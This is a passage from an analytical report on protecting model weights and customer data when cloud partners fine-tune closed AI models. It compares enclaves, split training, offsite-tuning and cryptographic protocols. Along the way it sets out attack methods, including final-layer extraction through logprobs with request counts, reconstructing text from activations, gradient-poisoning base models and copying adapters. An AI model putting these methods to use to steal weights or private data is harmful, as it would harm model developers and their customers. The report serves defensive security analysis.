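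Some of the settings could expose the weights if AWS doesn't check them. In one of the Vertex AI attacks, Unit 42 replaced the container named in a model's settings with its own. If SageMaker let a customer pair a Nova checkpoint with a container the customer had built, the customer's code could read the weights directly. AWS lists the container images it supports and presumably rejects others, but it doesn't describe how it does this.

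The sample code also turns on network isolation, which stops the container from making outbound connections. AWS recommends this "for enhanced security". A customer who wanted to steal Nova's weights would turn isolation off, so the setting protects them only if AWS makes it compulsory.

AWS also tells customers to give the role full access to S3, its storage service. The role can then read anything that a bucket's owner permits, so Amazon has to use the access rules on its own bucket to keep customers out.

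Customers can request the logprobs of up to 20 tokens at each position and restrict the answer to a list of tokens they choose. This combination might make it easier to extract a model's final matrix. Carlini and colleagues had to raise tokens' logits to bring them into the visible top five. Here, a customer could list any 20 tokens and see their relative scores at once, but only if Amazon's software calculates logprobs after applying the restriction.

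Suppose it does work, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. Each request must share one token with the others so that the attacker can compare scores, which leaves 19 new tokens per request. Covering the vocabulary takes about 5,300 requests per prompt, and the attack needs about 4,100 prompts, for a total of nearly 22 million requests. At 100 requests a second, that would take two and a half days. The attacker would get only the final layer, and nobody appears to have tried this on Nova.

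Competitors can also infer something about the models' size from the list of supported hardware. Nova Micro can run on a machine with a single 48 GB chip without being compressed to 8 bits. At two bytes per parameter, it must have fewer than 24 billion parameters, unless Amazon's software keeps part of the model elsewhere. This may be of some interest to competitors, but it doesn't help them copy the weights.

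### The case for trusting a cloud operator

Large cloud operators have spent years isolating customers from one another, and a young AI company might struggle to build equally good systems. At Microsoft, for example, employees who review flagged prompts must use specially secured workstations, look up individual requests and get temporary approval from a manager. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there. These rules protect customers' prompts rather than OpenAI's weights, but an operator that has them can apply similar rules to weights.

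Developers also rent much of their computing power from the same cloud companies. If a developer ran its models itself on rented machines instead of letting a partner run them, the weights would still be in the partner's data centres. The developer would control the software that runs the models, but would still depend on the partner's buildings and hardware, and often on its lower-level software.

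Customers also benefit if the developer can't see their data. A bank that already stores its records on Azure can tune an OpenAI model without giving OpenAI the training file, so an intruder at OpenAI wouldn't find the file.

### The case against

The partner's staff, suppliers and software give attackers more ways to reach the weights. A developer can patch its own systems the day it learns of a flaw, but it may not hear about a flaw in the partner's systems. Large clouds can also fail to isolate customers from one another, as the ChaosDB and Azurescape vulnerabilities showed on Azure.

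Each additional region is another place to defend, and operators differ in how widely they spread models. AWS serves custom Nova models from SageMaker in only two regions, Virginia and Oregon. Nova Forge customers can't use Bedrock inference in Oregon, so AWS's *Nova Forge Region Availability* suggests using SageMaker there or copying the model to Virginia, which creates a second stored copy. By contrast, Microsoft's global training tier can send jobs outside the customer's region.

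A developer that can't see customers' activity may also miss an attack on its weights. It might easily recognize thousands of training jobs with almost identical examples as a warning, but only the cloud operator would see them.

In June 2026, Bedrock had a setting that let AWS share customers' prompts and answers with model developers, and some models required it. By October, AWS had stopped sharing them, though this change covered only ordinary requests. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 must normally let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Anthropic requires human review, but AWS does this itself and doesn't pass the text on.

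This arrangement gives customers more privacy, but Anthropic has to rely on AWS to recognise an attack. AWS staff may read traffic that AWS software has flagged, which is an exception to the "zero operator access" policy described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

### What developers disclose about partners

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only to Microsoft. AWS's abuse-detection rules now cover OpenAI models on Bedrock besides the open-weight ones, which implies that AWS runs closed OpenAI models too. There is no sign that AWS fine-tunes them.

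In the same VentureBeat article, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", the terabyte-sized file containing Claude's weights. Bedrock was already serving Claude by then, so AWS also had at least one copy. Clinton's team could set conditions for AWS but couldn't run its defences.

Developers have published little about those conditions. Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a documentation rule, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the security terms of its cloud contracts, such as whether the developer may inspect a partner's systems or how quickly the partner must report a break-in.

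The extra risk from fine-tuning depends partly on whether the partner already serves the model. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models for inference, so fine-tuning them on Azure adds training systems and adapters but doesn't give another company the weights. If a developer gave a new partner its weights only for fine-tuning, it would take on all the risks of a second company holding them for the sake of one service.

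## Keeping base weights and customer data secret from each other

When a cloud company tunes another developer's model, its staff and systems may be able to reach both the developer's weights and the customer's data. A developer that runs its own training doesn't have to share its weights with a cloud company, but it still receives the customer's examples. The gradient for each matrix depends on both the customer's text and the weights that processed it, so neither side can simply keep its own part on its own machines.

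Researchers have tried hiding the computation in protected hardware, giving the customer only part of the model, and calculating on values that neither side can read. Each method removes the need to trust the provider's staff but requires trust in something else.

| Method | Where training happens | What the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | On protected machines that hold both the weights and the data | The chip makers and the approved program |
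| Split training | The first layers run at the customer, the rest at the provider | That the numbers they exchange don't reveal the text |
| Offsite-tuning | At the customer, on a compressed stand-in for the model | That the stand-in isn't worth stealing |
| Cryptographic protocol | On both sides' machines, using hidden values | The mathematics, and usually that both sides follow the rules |

### Training inside protected hardware

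To train inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the provider encrypts the stored weights and lets the customer inspect the training program. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a digest of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The provider's key service checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the digest matches the approved program. The customer makes the same check, called attestation, before sending any data. Administrators can stop the job but shouldn't be able to read its memory.

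Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this design for inference but excludes fine-tuning from its scope. It says that every party must be able to inspect the program's source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. Otherwise, whoever built the program could have added a function that copies out the weights or the data. But the code that runs a model usually reveals its architecture, which the developer of a closed model may want to keep secret. An outside auditor could inspect the code instead, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

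*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* tested this kind of two-sided check on Google Cloud, using Intel's enclave technology. One party owned an adapter, another owned the prompts, and the base model was public. Before one run, an automatic update had changed three startup settings, so the verifier rejected the machine and withheld the adapter's key.

The study covers inference only. With the same software and the same 400 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model took an average of 15.115 seconds to answer a request on a protected CPU, about 37 times as long as the 0.414 seconds it took on an Nvidia H20 GPU in confidential mode. Another CPU test averaged 11.066 seconds, but it used different software and prompts and included network time. Training a large model at the CPU's speed would be impractically slow, so the GPUs have to be inside the protected area too.

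NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight of its Blackwell GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), data inside a GPU's own memory is unencrypted, and the older Hopper generation also leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. If a full fine-tuning job splits the model across Hopper GPUs, someone who physically tapped those links could collect the weights sent over them.

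### What confidential training costs

In June 2026, two groups from confidential-computing companies measured training speed on eight-GPU machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026) timed training steps on two in-house models in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, fine-tuned two open-weight models and reported lost throughput, which the table converts into extra time. A job that loses 32.3% of its throughput takes 1 / 0.677 = 1.48 times as long.

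| Job | GPUs | Extra time in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 B200 | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 | 11% |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | 22% |
| LoRA, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | 27% |
| LoRA, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | 42% |

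Confidential mode slows training by encrypting traffic and by delaying the commands that the CPU sends to the GPUs, but it barely slows the arithmetic. On a B300, issuing one command took 26 microseconds in confidential mode and 7.4 without it. Verma and Drean think LoRA slows down more because each step involves less arithmetic but nearly as much coordination. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the whole slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. The two groups used different training software, which may explain much of the gap between their results.

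These overheads look acceptable for a valuable model, but both groups kept their jobs on a single machine. In March, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had argued that memory limits make it impractical to fine-tune large models entirely inside enclaves. The 70-billion-parameter jobs show that it is practical when the job fits on one machine. Eight B200s have about 1,464 GB of usable memory in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to fully fine-tune a model of about 90 billion parameters, before counting activations. With LoRA, a much larger model would fit, since a trillion-parameter base takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits.

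Larger jobs need several machines, which makes confidential mode harder to use. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go through the CPUs at each end, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB a second per GPU. They expect a coming hardware standard, TDISP, to make this unnecessary, but their system didn't yet support it. No one seems to have published measurements of confidential fine-tuning across many Blackwell machines.

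Jin and colleagues propose training on ordinary hardware and auditing the job afterwards. The provider saves the state of the computation at intervals and sends the customer a digest of each saved state. The customer later picks some stretches of the computation at random, and an enclave repeats them to check that the results match. This could catch a provider that used the wrong data or a cheaper model. But it doesn't hide the customer's data from the provider, and it could make the weights less secure. With full fine-tuning, the saved states include the model's parameters, so the provider would be storing more copies of the altered model.

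### Giving the customer part of the model

In split training, the customer keeps its text on its own machines. It runs the model's first few layers there and sends only the resulting activations to the provider. The provider runs the remaining layers and sends gradients back.

The activations reveal most of the customer's text. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, after its sixth layer and tried to reconstruct 256 passages of 32 tokens each. Their attacker saw the traffic between the two parts and had the original weights of the customer's layers. The provider of a closed model would also have those weights, since it supplied the layers.

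The attacker first ran 32 public passages through those layers and fitted a formula that turns activations back into likely tokens. It then rebuilt each private passage from left to right, keeping the guesses whose activations best matched the ones it had observed. This recovered 94.2% of tokens and rebuilt 13.7% of passages without a mistake. Adding the gradients raised those figures to 97.4% and 37.8%.

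One defence blends each activation with a decoy. The attacker could then rebuild at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but still recovered 83–91% of the tokens, so a confidential letter would remain readable.

A dishonest provider can also tamper with what it sends customers. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks in which the server sends back false gradients that steer the customer's layers towards outputs it can easily decode. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) studied a system in which customers download a base model, train LoRA adapters on their own machines and send back only the gradients. The researchers altered the base model so that each column of the gradient for the matrix B consisted mostly of one token from the customer's text. A rank-16 adapter could reveal up to 16 tokens per layer this way, and the attack uses several layers to collect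 more. Customers who accept layers from a provider have no easy way to notice such changes.

Split training also exports base weights. In the 80-layer model from the earlier adapter example, every customer would get a copy of the first six layers, which hold about 5.1 billion parameters. Those layers aren't a working model, but they contain several times as many parameters as anyone could extract by attacking the final layer.

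Offsite-tuning, proposed in 2023, moves all the training to the customer. As *PEMA* (2023) summarises it, the provider compresses the middle of the model to make an emulator, bringing the model down to about a third of its size. The provider then sends the emulator to the customer together with exact copies of several layers from the beginning and end of the model. The customer trains only those outer layers, which serve as the adapter, and returns them. The provider puts them back around the original middle layers. *GradOT* (2025) writes the customer's version as

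M̂ = A₂ ∘ Ê ∘ A₁

where A₁ and A₂ are the outer layers, Ê is the emulator, and the circles mean that each part feeds into the next.

The emulator has to resemble the original closely enough for the training to transfer, but a closer match reveals more of the original. *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) reports that the tuned layers work better in the full model than in the emulator, and treats this gap as evidence that the method protects the model. But the customer keeps a tuned emulator that has a higher average score across eight tasks than the provider's untuned original, and may have little reason to pay for the full version. The first of two models averaged 41.9% before tuning, while its emulator averaged 37.7% before tuning and 45.4% afterwards. The second model shows the same pattern.

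The customer keeps its data on its own systems during training, but the provider receives the tuned layers, which may retain traces of that data. The provider also sees every prompt the customer later sends to the finished model.

### Calculating on hidden values

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) applies it to open-weight models. The customer keeps the adapter and sends encrypted inputs to a server, which multiplies them by the base matrices. The customer decrypts each result and performs the steps that aren't simple multiplications.

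The encryption would protect the customer's data, but it would not stop the customer from copying a closed model's weights. For each token, the customer would know both the input x and the output Wx, and after enough tokens could solve for W, as with the leaked activations described earlier.

Secure multi-party computation can hide values from both sides. It splits each secret number into two shares that look random on their own. To hide 42, the software could give one party 77 and the other 65, which add up to 142, or 42 after dropping the hundreds. The parties can add hidden numbers or multiply them by public ones without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers.

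Earlier protocols for secure fine-tuning opened some intermediate values to the owner of the data, on the grounds that none of these values was the adapter itself. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, attacked three of them, one based on split training, one on homomorphic encryption and one on multi-party computation, and showed that the opened values give the adapter away. They consider a provider that trains a private adapter for a public base model on another company's data. At each step, the data owner sees what the current adapter produces for inputs that the data owner supplied. To copy the adapter, the data owner creates a blank one with the same dimensions and trains it until it produces the same values. In symbols, it looks for the adapter θ̂ that minimises

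Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²

where X is a batch of inputs, o is the set of values the protocol opened, and g gives the values that the copied adapter produces.

One batch of 32 examples was enough to copy the model. The split-training protocol reveals the activations of the adapted layers, and a copy made from these chose the same label as the original for 99.2% of inputs on a test of whether film reviews are positive. The other two protocols reveal only logits. Against them, the copy agreed on about 94% of inputs, and the data owner had to add public sentences to the batch as extra queries. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because on the three easier tasks a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed with the provider's on up to 92.2% of inputs. On the hardest task, the attack clearly raised agreement, from at most 72.4% to at least 82.9%.

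Xie and colleagues' own protocol, VeilTune, reveals nothing to the data owner. The data owner runs the lower layers itself, which it can do because the base model is public and those layers have no adapter. It then splits the resulting activations into shares, and the provider splits the adapter into shares too. The forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer all run on shares, and only the provider learns the finished adapter.

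They tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 with about 355 million parameters, using 16 training examples per category. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. On the film reviews, 150 steps took 2.5 hours over a fast local network and 27.7 hours over a simulated long-distance connection, and each party communicated 3.9 TB. One step on 32 short sentences took about a minute. On longer restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, communication rose to 20.5 TB, and the protocol discarded about half the steps because of arithmetic errors.

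VeilTune relies on both parties following the protocol, and on a third party that prepares random numbers and colludes with neither. It also can't hide a closed base model. Multiplying by the base weights needs no communication only because those weights are public. If they were secret, each multiplication would need an exchange of messages, and the data owner couldn't run the lower layers alone. An earlier system that trained all of RoBERTa-large's weights in hidden form gives a rough idea of the overhead. It took 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB on the film reviews, and RoBERTa-large is about 200 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model.

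### What a valid attestation leaves open

For a closed model, that leaves enclaves as the only practical option. They remove some of the exposure, since a partner's administrators can't read weights that a job has moved to the host's memory, and a properly configured enclave writes no crash dumps. A developer could give a partner encrypted weights and keep control of the key.

An enclave leaves the customer's own routes to the model open. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it has a flaw. The program still has to read the customer's files alongside the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list errors in reading data as a way to take over an enclave. A malicious adapter file that exploited a flaw in the loader would work as well inside an enclave as outside one.

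The approved program may also leak through its normal outputs. Exact training losses would still let a customer measure the base model, and a merged checkpoint written to ordinary storage would be a complete model. The tuned model could repeat its training data to anyone allowed to query it. Differential privacy reduces this last risk, though it doesn't protect the base weights. It limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way to fine-tune Google's open-weight Gemma models with differential privacy.

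An operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still learn something from indirect clues such as timing, known as side channels. The Intel TDX study cites attacks in which the operator counts a protected program's instructions or makes it run one step at a time. Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit such leaks.

Control of the keys matters as much as the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key service's rules can in effect decrypt the weights. A thief might find it easier to trick an employee with that access than to attack the chip.

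Hiding customers' data also makes some attacks harder to spot. A provider can normally check training data for signs of an attack or for examples that teach harmful behaviour. If it can't see the data, it has to run those checks inside the enclave and let customers inspect them, which would help attackers learn to avoid the checks.

### Who uses these methods

No company appears to use any of these methods in production to fine-tune closed models for customers. The nearest example involves open-weight models. Tinfoil (2026) describes a customer, Workshop Labs, that is building a private service on Tinfoil's enclaves. Customers' data enters an enclave encrypted, the fine-tuning happens there, and the tuned weights never leave. This is meant to prevent even Workshop Labs from reading the data. The system doesn't have to hide the base models, because anyone can download them.

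Google rents out confidential GPU machines where customers can run their own fine-tuning. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces that Apple's private AI service, which handles users' requests, is expanding to Google's protected hardware, but it doesn't mention using that hardware to tune Gemini. Google may not be able to tune Gemini confidentially on its own chips, because its TPUs don't yet support confidential computing (*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*).

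Scale would be a problem for Amazon if it moved fine-tuning into enclaves. Full fine-tuning of Nova 2 Lite takes at least four machines, and the published tests of confidential training on current GPUs have used no more than one. LoRA jobs and older, smaller models would be easier to move, and they make up much of what customers can tune today.
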